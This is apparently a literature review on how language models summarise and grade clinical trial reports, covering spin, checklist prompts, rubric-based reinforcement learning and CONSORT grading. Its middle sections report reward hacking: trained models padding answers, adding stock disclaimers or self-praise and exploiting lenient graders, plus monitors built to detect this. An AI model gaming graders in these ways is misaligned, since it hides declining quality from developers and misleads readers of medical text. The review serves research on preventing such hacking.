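A model's temperature setting controls how random its text is, and developers can't count on a low temperature to prevent exaggeration. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0, because the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, which is what a temperature of 0 amounts to, consistently increased distortion. Both results may be right, since the two studies measured different faults in different models.

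### How spin affects human readers

A summary can also exaggerate by repeating spin from its source. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) measured how much spin sways clinicians by randomly assigning 300 of them to read a cancer trial abstract either with its original spin or rewritten without it. All the trials had a nonsignificant primary outcome. The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

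According to The ASCO Post, the average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (95% CI 0.07 to 1.35). Clinicians who read the version with spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed that the conclusion didn't fit the results.

These readers were people who had written trial reports, trial investigators and grant reviewers, who probably resist spin better than most people. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"* reports larger effects on patients and caregivers who read news stories about drug studies. For stories about late-stage randomized trials, spin raised the perceived benefit by 2.3 points (1.4 to 3.2).

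Complete reporting may offer readers some protection from overstated conclusions. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment with 567 Japanese primary care doctors. The researchers made sure that every abstract stated its primary outcome and the result, and overstated conclusions did not change the doctors' average rating of validity. Even so, 44% of those who read an overstated conclusion rated its validity at least 5 out of 10. No group read abstracts without the primary outcome, so the experiment can't show how much the added information helped.

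### How spin affects models

Yun and colleagues gave Boutron's 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 models, all now old, and asked the same question about benefit. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the difference for clinicians. Every model was more susceptible to spin than the clinicians were, though the models' average is not so far from the result for patients and news stories.

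When asked to detect spin, the models averaged 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. Six models detected spin with more than 80% accuracy, but it still generally affected them more than it affected the clinicians.

The test may have made the models look worse by requiring a number with no explanation, so they could not work through the results in writing. The two versions in each pair also differ in more than tone. In a trial of a cervical screening method, the version with spin highlights a better detection rate among women with mildly abnormal test results, while the rewritten version gives the nonsignificant rate for all the women. A small difference in the models' answers is therefore reasonable, but 3.38 points is far too much for trials that all missed their primary outcome.

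Yun and colleagues also had the models summarize each abstract for a fifth grader. One abstract described a trial in children with leukemia. Given the version with spin, a small Gemini model wrote that overall survival was about the same in both groups, but also that "using Treatment A itself was a good thing for survival". Given the version without spin, it wrote that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine.

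Three models then rated the benefit of the treatments from these plain-language summaries alone. The ratings for summaries of abstracts with and without spin differed by 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rating, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B, a biomedical model. These differences are close to those for the original abstracts, so simplifying the text did not remove the spin. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether it added any. They also did not test human readers, and the raters were susceptible to spin, so a parent reading the same summaries might be misled more or less than these figures suggest.

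### Detecting spin before interpreting the trial

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the effect. They gave the model the correct label for whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier verdict, or had it judge spin and then rate the benefit in a single prompt. In all three, they defined spin and told the model to be more skeptical if it was present.

The researchers repeated the tests on 150 abstracts that contained spin, taken from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote a version of each abstract without spin, so the pairs are semi-synthetic. The table shows how many points higher the models rated the benefit when an abstract contained spin.

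| Prompt | 30 original pairs | 150 semi-synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Question about benefit only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Model's own earlier verdict supplied | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Correct label supplied | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Detect spin, then rate | 1.14 | Less improvement than on the original pairs |

On the original pairs, asking the models to detect spin before rating the benefit removed about two-thirds of the effect and brought them fairly close to the clinicians' 0.71. For the cervical screening trial, GPT-4o Mini had rated the benefit 7 with spin and 3 without. With the combined prompt, its ratings were 4 and 2.

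Oddly, this worked better than supplying the correct answer. Perhaps a model relies more on the results when it has to judge the abstract itself. The combined prompt may also have made the models more cautious about every treatment, since GPT-4o Mini gave a lower rating even to the version without spin. Lower ratings for both versions can shrink the difference between them even if the models understand the trial no better.

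The result did not replicate well on the semi-synthetic pairs, where supplying the correct label helped most and the models' own verdicts didn't help at all. Those verdicts were less reliable, with an average accuracy of 60%. The effect of spin was also smaller to begin with, possibly because GPT-4o had removed less of it than Boutron's team had. A new abstract has no correct label unless someone has already checked it, so a developer would usually have to rely on one of the weaker methods.

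A more important limit for this purpose is that Yun and colleagues tested all three remedies on ratings. They did not ask the models to detect spin and then write a summary. A model might lower its rating of a treatment and still repeat the abstract's flattering conclusion.

### Narrower questions about spin

A more detailed definition of spin may help models detect it more reliably. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. The model scored each of Boutron's 60 abstracts four times and was right in 230 of 240 cases. It caught every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged about one in 12 of the others. Yun and colleagues used a short definition with two examples, but they did not test GPT-4 Turbo, so the better result may be due to the model rather than the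 prompt.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint, without using the word "spin". OpenAI's o1 answered correctly for 97% of trials when given the title and abstract, and for 92% when given only the conclusions. A trial's conclusions may be misleading if they suggest success but the full abstract shows failure.

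This happened with ten trials. Six did not mention the primary endpoint in their conclusions, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed up primary and secondary endpoints. The other two were false alarms, because their conclusions correctly stated which treatment was better and the model did not identify that treatment as the control. Among ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly from the conclusions, only one left out the overall primary result.

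A developer could run the same test on a model's summary by asking a model to judge from the summary's conclusion whether the trial succeeded, then comparing the answer with the source. Koechli and colleagues applied the test only to published abstracts of trials with two groups and one primary endpoint, and they don't consider the method reliable enough to run without human review.

Specific instructions can also make a model too strict. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether small open models could tell if a reported outcome matched the planned primary outcome, a step in detecting switched outcomes. One model, OLMo, accepted reported outcomes that covered only part of the planned one, so they added an instruction to reject partial matches. Two of the four models improved, but Llama 3 then recognized only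 33% of true matches, down from 58%.

The best combination of three models was right for 90% of pairs. This is only 11 percentage points more than a program that always answered "different" would have scored, because 79% of the pairs did not match. The researchers did this work in 2024 and 2025 with models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of what larger models can do now. It does show that a developer should test a new instruction on each model before relying on it.

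### General and specific instructions

Asking for accuracy made most summaries broader, while asking about spin made interpretations more cautious. Specific instructions may work where general ones don't, which would fit the human trials, where reminders achieved little and requests about particular sentences achieved much more. But neither model experiment compared a general instruction with a specific one on the same task. The two experiments also tested different models for different faults, and one scored summaries while the other scored ratings.

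The better argument for specific instructions is that people can check whether a model followed them. The instruction "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't define what counts as inaccurate. If the model is instead asked whether the primary outcome was significant, a grader can compare its answer with the source.

However, a specific check catches only the fault it describes. Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. The instruction might have prevented the present-tense claim about dulaglutide, but not the breast cancer abstract's claim that fulvestrant "was at least as effective", which is already in the past tense. A check for spin in null results would not apply to the dulaglutide trial, which had a positive result, so a specification for trial summaries needs both checks. Belem and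 colleagues found that prompts reduced distortions of certainty without eliminating them, so someone still has to check the finished text.

### Exaggeration in complete summaries

Prediction 5 was that presence items would make summaries more complete without making their conclusions more cautious. None of these experiments added presence items to a prompt or measured completeness, so the prediction remains untested.

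Yun and colleagues' results give it some indirect support. The two versions of the breast cancer abstract contain the same hazard ratio and confidence interval and get the same checklist score. Across the 30 pairs, favorable wording was still associated with much higher ratings, although some pairs also differed in the results they emphasized. Including the right numbers does not seem to be enough to protect a model from a misleading conclusion.

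Koechli and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt the prediction. Six of the ten conclusions that o1 misread left out the primary endpoint. CONSORT for Abstracts requires the primary result but doesn't require it in the conclusion, so an abstract can report a null result in the results section and omit it from the conclusion. A checklist item requiring the conclusion to state the primary result might therefore reduce exaggeration as well as omissions.

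## Experiments that train models on checklist scores

In 2025 and 2026, several teams used checklist scores to train models to answer medical and science questions or follow everyday instructions. None of these teams trained models to summarize trials.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about summaries. Most of the questions came without a source text, so the researchers could check whether an answer was true but not whether it was faithful. The answers could also grow several times longer, which a word limit would prevent in an abstract. Each question usually had its own rubric, whereas the same CONSORT items apply to every trial. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

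### From checklist score to training

In the most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model first writes several responses to the same prompt, often 16. A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether each response meets each item, which sets *x*ᵢ to 1 or 0 as in the earlier score formula. Items that describe something unwanted now have a negative weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

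reward = (Σ₊ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ₋ |*w*ᵢ|(1 − *x*ᵢ)) / Σ |*w*ᵢ|.

The first sum covers the items with positive weights and the second those with negative weights. Suppose a rubric for trial summaries weights harms at 3, registration at 1 and an unsupported claim of benefit at −4. A summary that reports the harms, omits the registration and makes no unsupported claim scores (3 + 4)/8 = 0.875. A summary that reports both the harms and the registration but adds the unsupported claim scores 4/8 = 0.5, the same as an empty summary.

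The training algorithm then compares each reward with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A single grading error can therefore reverse the effect of a response on training, as Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric*. Suppose four summaries score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, but the last got 0.2 of its score because the grader mistook a stock phrase for a report of harms. Its correct score would be 0.5, which is below average, but the error gives it the highest score, so training makes it more likely.

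### Gains in following instructions

The best evidence for checklist rewards comes from Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and showed a 72-billion-parameter model responses of varying quality, as examples of what could go wrong. The model then wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction.

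Instead of using GRPO, the researchers trained on pairs of responses. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote two responses to each instruction, and the larger model graded each response 25 times on every item and averaged the grades. If a program could check an item, such as whether a certain word appears, the program's result counted too. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the small model to prefer the response with the higher weighted average.

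The table compares the small model before training with three trained versions of it. One learned from the checklists, another from the same grader's overall score without a checklist, and the third from Skywork, a reward model that other developers had trained to score responses.

| Benchmark | Before | Checklists | Grader without checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
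| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

Checklists were the only kind of feedback that improved scores on all five benchmarks. Training with the same grader but no checklist lowered all five, so the gains came from breaking the judgment into specific questions, not just from using a larger grader model. The first three benchmarks test whether responses satisfy explicit constraints, which is close to what the training rewarded. Skywork did better on the other two, which test general helpfulness.

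In early experiments, models trained on checklist scores sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which the researchers took as a sign of reward hacking. They therefore added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the response address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information", and in a suitable tone. This requirement largely checks that unwanted content is absent, so the good results are evidence for checklists that guard against padding, not for lists of required content alone.

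*FaithMed* (2026), a medical study, also reports benefits from training a model with clinician-designed rubrics that rewarded individual steps of its reasoning. The model's answers became more accurate and its reasoning more faithful.

### Credit that stronger graders reject

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a rising score means better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model that Viswanathan and colleagues used, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but did not influence training. On medical answers written before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of items and the strong grader on 92%.

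The researchers measured reward hacking with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they identified the items that the training grader had begun to credit since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted items and all three panel models reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

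Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel considered most of the newly credited items unmet. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medicine. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Training with the weak grader still raised the panel's score for the medical answers at first, from 0.25 to 0.38 after 250 steps. The panel's score then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

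The panel can make mistakes too. On another set of answers, the panel models agreed with human experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, so the exploitation rates under the strong grader may partly reflect the panel's mistakes. This is less of a problem for the weak grader, which agreed with the experts less often and whose exploitation rate climbed during training.

### Three kinds of grading error

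The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the training grader had wrongly credited each of 53,447 items, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The table's examples are hypothetical and show how the same errors could affect a trial summary.

| Error | Share | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a compound item that the response only partly meets | 36% | The summary gives the eligibility criteria but not the settings, and the grader awards the full point. |
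| Treating implied content as stated | 35% | The summary mentions a placebo, and the grader infers that it says who was blinded. |
| Accepting a loose match | 29% | The summary calls the drug "well tolerated", and the grader counts this as reporting the harms in each group. |

The instructions told the grader to reject an item unless the response met every part of it, but the most common specific mistake, at 33% of all cases, was accepting an item when the response contained only one of two required elements. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and hardly changed during training or between subjects. A better grader may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes less often, which is a reason to split compound CONSORT items before using them as a reward.

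Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether graders give credit only when the required content is present. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for an item and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the point in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the graders awarded the point in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore made the graders less likely to award the point, but they still awarded it far too often.

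In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's response only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the grader still awards the point.

### A higher score for a worse answer

Better grading solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical prompts using the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

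The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Presence items, such as mentioning a fact, including a disclaimer or using a certain style, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Items that required correctness or forbade something made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other items met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

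The researchers stress that this link is a correlation. They did not train a second model on rubrics with more weight on errors and unwanted content, which would have tested whether the imbalance caused the decline. They found smaller losses when they tested the trained model on questions from HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to such items. But the model had learned from the original, lopsided rubrics, so this comparison cannot show that training on more balanced rubrics would have produced a better model. They also did only one training run for each setting.

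The instructions for judging without a rubric may also have widened the gap. The panel had to count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Patients may well share this preference, but it lowers the scores of long answers even if each claim in them is as reliable as before.

Some evidence suggests this happened. Answers that met more presence items tended to contain more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was not noticeably higher. Much of the loss in correctness may therefore come from length. A 250-word limit would prevent that growth, but a model could still replace a useful sentence with a stock phrase.

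The same data suggest that training may not be necessary. When the untrained model received the rubric in its prompt, the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75, about twice the best score that the model trained with the weak grader reached without the rubric. This comparison favors prompting, because about half of the rubrics' weight was on specific facts, so the prompt contained many of the answers. A CONSORT item specifies only the kind of information to look for. But a developer can include the same CONSORT list in the prompt for every trial, so there is little reason to train a model on it before testing how well prompting works.

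### Dropping items at random

One remedy is to vary which items are scored during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random portion of each rubric at every training step and scored all responses to the same prompt on the remaining items. A shortcut that satisfies one item therefore doesn't raise the score when that item is removed. The method needs no extra grading.

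GPT-4o-mini graded the responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, checked progress on separate test questions. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The table shows the average score Claude gave late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Parameters | Medicine: all items | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: all items | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
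|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, raising scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. Dropping 60% of the items was slightly worse than dropping none, possibly because too few remained to cover everything that mattered.

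The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained most versions only once, but they repeated the run that produced the 3-point gain, and the second run scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gains in science, which are larger and appear at all three sizes.

Rubrics often contain several items that measure nearly the same thing, so a model can still earn credit for a shortcut through one item when another is missing. Dropping similar items together gave scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping items separately. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the second runs of each method on the medium-sized model in medicine. In the first runs, dropping items separately gave higher scores.

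A developer could get much of the same benefit by stopping training early, because the peak scores in medicine were almost equal with and without dropout. The developer would need a stronger grader to tell when the peak has passed. Dropout may also be less effective with CONSORT, because the researchers found that it mainly preserved the content specific to each question, and CONSORT's items are the same for every trial.

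### Penalties and linked items

Since most rubrics reward inclusion, an obvious remedy is to add penalties. Yang and colleagues mention a method that adds a fixed set of negative items for known failures, but they object to the effort of writing them. With CONSORT, that effort would be modest because the same set could be used for every trial. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest targeted negative items but do not test them.

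The weight of a penalty or reward matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training, items that forbade something had only 5% of the weight, and compliance with them fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), as the weight of a faithfulness reward increased from 0 to 0.5, a medical model's faithfulness score rose from 58.7 to 82.6 and its accuracy rose slightly, from 74.56% to 75.12%. At a weight of 1.0, faithfulness reached 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.05%. These differences in accuracy are small, but a model summarizing a trial could similarly avoid every penalty by never saying whether the treatment worked.

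A weighted sum also lets easy items make up for a serious fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as an incentive for reward hacking and describes grouping items so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. For the breast cancer abstract, a developer could give no credit for the primary result unless the conclusion also fits it. Naming the sponsor could not then offset a misleading conclusion as easily. Grouping has the same disadvantage as compound items without partial credit.

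### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can search for gaps in a rubric before a model finds them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad response that passes every item. If a second model confirms that the response has a serious fault, a third revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response now fails and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

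In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, but the revised one also catches the false location.

On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, versus 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The figure was 71.7% when the models only described possible faults without writing a bad response, so most of the benefit depended on a concrete example. The researchers then trained three small models on general chat requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

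The researchers did not measure an exploitation rate. Their evidence on reward hacking is indirect, mainly gains that remained after they adjusted for length and formatting. The process also relies on a model to recognize faults, and any fault it misses stays open to exploitation. But the process suits CONSORT well, because a developer would need to repair the list only once. The breast cancer abstract with spin could be the first test.

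### Revising a rubric during training

A model may still find gaps in the rubric that nobody anticipated, so Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training. After each stage, their system rewrites unclear items and gives more weight to the kinds of item that the model often fails. It accepts a new wording only if the grader's judgments move closer to a panel's and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

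The system also changes how items earn credit. The grader gives each item three scores, for whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a stock phrase that appears to satisfy the requirement should still earn little credit because of its low content score.

Of the tests in these studies, PubMedQA is the closest to summarizing trials. The model reads a research abstract, answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe, and gives its reasons. The rubric has three positive and three negative items, and one of the negative items penalizes contradicting or overstating the abstract. In an example about movement of the prostate bed, the area treated after surgery, the system clarified which claims would overstate the findings and raised the penalty from 6 to 8 points.

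The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models. "Best rival" is the best result among three other training algorithms.

| Model | Before training | GRPO with a fixed rubric | Best rival | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

The gains range from 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO, but only from 0.2 to 1.8 over the best rival. With one training run per setting, differences that small could be due to chance. The test also measures whether the answer is right, not how often the explanation overstates the abstract, so it doesn't show that the penalty worked.

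Training on only the finished rubric barely helped. On HealthBench's hardest questions, a model scored 8.8 before training, 9.0 after training on that rubric from the start, and 13.0 after training on a rubric that was revised along the way. If this holds more widely, developers would have to repeat the revisions with their own model rather than reuse a finished rubric from someone else's training run.

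### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking is hard to study because researchers rarely know when it begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known bias in the grader. Their setup, CHERRL, adds a bonus whenever a response has a certain feature. They tested four such features (particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a special format), each on two kinds of task, with a 4-billion-parameter model.

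The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find a shortcut sooner if the feature was already common in good responses. This suggests that a model could quickly learn to exploit stock phrases in trial summaries, such as "well tolerated", because they also appear in many competent abstracts. Training without the bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

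The researchers also built an agent that reads the training logs and compares early responses with later ones. The agent was not told what the researchers had planted, but it found the shortcut in all six runs and identified when it began more accurately than general coding agents did. Two simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, each missed the shortcut in three runs. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent reports the problem but does not fix it.

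Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside grader. They give the model the rubric, have it write responses, and calculate how probable those responses would be if the model had not seen the rubric. As long as this probability rises relative to the probability with the rubric, the model is still learning to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's score was no help as a warning, because it was still near its highest point when training ended. But the measure only tracks how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is missing something.

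### Does quality outside the checklist decline?

Prediction 6 was that rewarding the checklist score would make qualities missing from the checklist decline. Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this for long answers to medical and science questions. With the strong grader, scores rose while correctness, relevance and conciseness fell. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in science, where the largest model, without dropout, eventually filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists until they reached the maximum length.

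The prediction was about a stricter test, in which readers compare summaries of equal length from before and after training. No team ran this test, but some results adjusted for length or style count against the prediction. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists raised the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval from 36.2 to 37.1 and the style-adjusted score on Arena-Hard from 42.8 to 48.4. *Rubric Armor* also reports gains after such adjustments. These benchmarks use models as judges and measure general helpfulness, so they could miss a loss of restraint or accuracy in a trial summary. Viswanathan and colleagues also put directness and tone on every checklist, so their checklists no longer omitted those qualities.

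The prediction is therefore well supported for rubrics that mostly reward inclusion when answers can be any length, but it is untested for summaries with a word limit. Under such a limit, every listed item would compete for space with whatever the list omits. Cautious wording would be especially likely to be lost, because the 2025 table for abstracts has only a loose entry for conclusions.

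## Tests of models as graders of checklist compliance

A checklist constrains a model's summaries only if a grader detects when a summary violates it. Training requires far more checks than people have time for, so the grader is usually another model. Several teams have tested how well models can judge whether trial reports and abstracts comply with CONSORT.

A grader can check whether a text mentions a checklist item, whether it reports the item adequately, and whether what it reports matches the source. Suppose a summary states that nausea affected 12% of patients on the drug and 10% on placebo, but the trial report gives 21% for the drug. The summary passes the first check because it mentions a harm. It also passes the second because it gives a figure for each group, whereas "well tolerated" would fail. Only comparing the summary with the trial report would reveal the error. The CONSORT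 studies test the first task and, to varying degrees, the second, but none tests the third, because the models were given only the text they were grading.

### How accuracy hides missed omissions

Most studies report accuracy, the share of decisions that match a human expert's. If 90 of 100 checklist items are reported and 10 are missing, a grader that always answers "reported" is right 90% of the time but finds no omissions. A second grader that finds 8 of the 10 omissions but wrongly flags 12 of the reported items is right only 86% of the time, yet it is the only one useful as a check. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is higher for the second grader (0.46) than for the first (0).

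*Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models*, by Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo, tested three chatbots on 50 trial manuscripts as submitted to *The BMJ*, before peer review. The study was presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing. In February 2025, the researchers asked the chatbots to complete the 37-item CONSORT checklist for each manuscript and extract the text that supported each entry. One of the researchers did the same by hand, as the reference.

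They report sensitivity and specificity without defining a positive result. Their figures are consistent only if about 15% of the items were positive, so "positive" presumably means that an item was missing. On that assumption, the table shows how each chatbot would classify 100 items on which it reached a decision.

| Grader | Correct decisions | Omissions found (of 15) | False alarms (of 85) | Items left undecided |
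|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reported" | 85 | 0 | 0 | None |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 9 | 29 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93 | 15 | 6 | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 8 | 1 | 20% |

Gemini and Claude were about equally accurate, but Gemini found almost every omission, while Claude missed nearly half. Di Girolamo and colleagues conclude that both models produced accurate checklists in over 90% of cases, but this figure excludes items on which the models gave no decision. Counting those items as failures lowers accuracy to 82% for Gemini and 74% for Claude.

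### Sixteen models on 150 trials

A larger study by He, Bian and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 150 trial reports. Two methodologists independently judged each report on 37 items, and a third settled their disagreements. The methodologists rated 70% of the items compliant, 15% non-compliant and 15% not applicable.

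The best kappa was 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 80.6% accurate, mostly because it recognized compliant items. On non-compliant items, GPT-5 mini had the best F1 score, 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. He et al. conclude that models can help with a first screening but are not reliable enough to assess papers on their own.

Some of the summary figures are inconsistent. With 70% of items compliant and 80.6% of decisions correct, kappa should be at least 0.36, so the researchers may have averaged some measures item by item. Even then, the scores on omissions would still be low. Stronger models have since come out, so the error rates may be out of date.

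The models repeatedly made two mistakes. They often cited a description of how investigators generated the random sequence as evidence that the investigators had concealed it. They also marked an item as not applicable when the paper failed to mention it. For example, if a paper mentioned no changes to the trial's methods, the models decided that the item on changes did not apply, while the experts called the omission a reporting failure.

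The experts' rule is open to dispute. In the audit of 21,041 trials, Srinivasan and colleagues applied the opposite rule to the same items and faulted their model for treating absent events as unreported. An answer that is correct in one study would therefore be wrong in the other, so a developer has to choose a rule before testing any grader. The choice is easier for summaries, because a grader using the "not reported" rule can check whether the source text mentions any changes.

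The prompt may also have contributed to the missed omissions. He and colleagues asked the models to list only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable and counted everything else as compliant, so any item a model overlooked passed automatically. Srinivasan and colleagues required a separate verdict on each item. In their benchmark of 50 trials, GPT-4o recognized only 75% of the reported items, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it caught roughly 85% of the missing ones. GPT-4o thus appeared lenient in the first study but strict in the second. The trials and human references also differed, so the prompt may not be the cause, but requiring a verdict on every item is an easy precaution.

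### Narrower questions

Broad checklist items such as "interventions" leave a grader to decide how much detail is enough. Jiang, Ying and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, replaced them with 119 specific questions. For one question, the grader identifies which parts of a drug's dosing schedule the paper mentions, choosing from the dose, the frequency, the duration or none of these. The researchers annotated 200 articles, the protocol and results paper for each of 100 trials, and tested GPT-4o on a fifth of them.

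GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.856. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 0.764, so the model closed about 40% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Its scores on individual questions ranged from 0.495 to 1. Two experts both rated 25 of the trials and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. Narrow questions may therefore make the human reference ratings more reliable, even if they don't make the model's task easy.

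In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic grade 41 trials against CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT with 11 additional items for trials of AI tools. A published review had already rated the trials. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the review on 86.5% of items, but with the researchers' own ratings of the same trials on only 81.6%.

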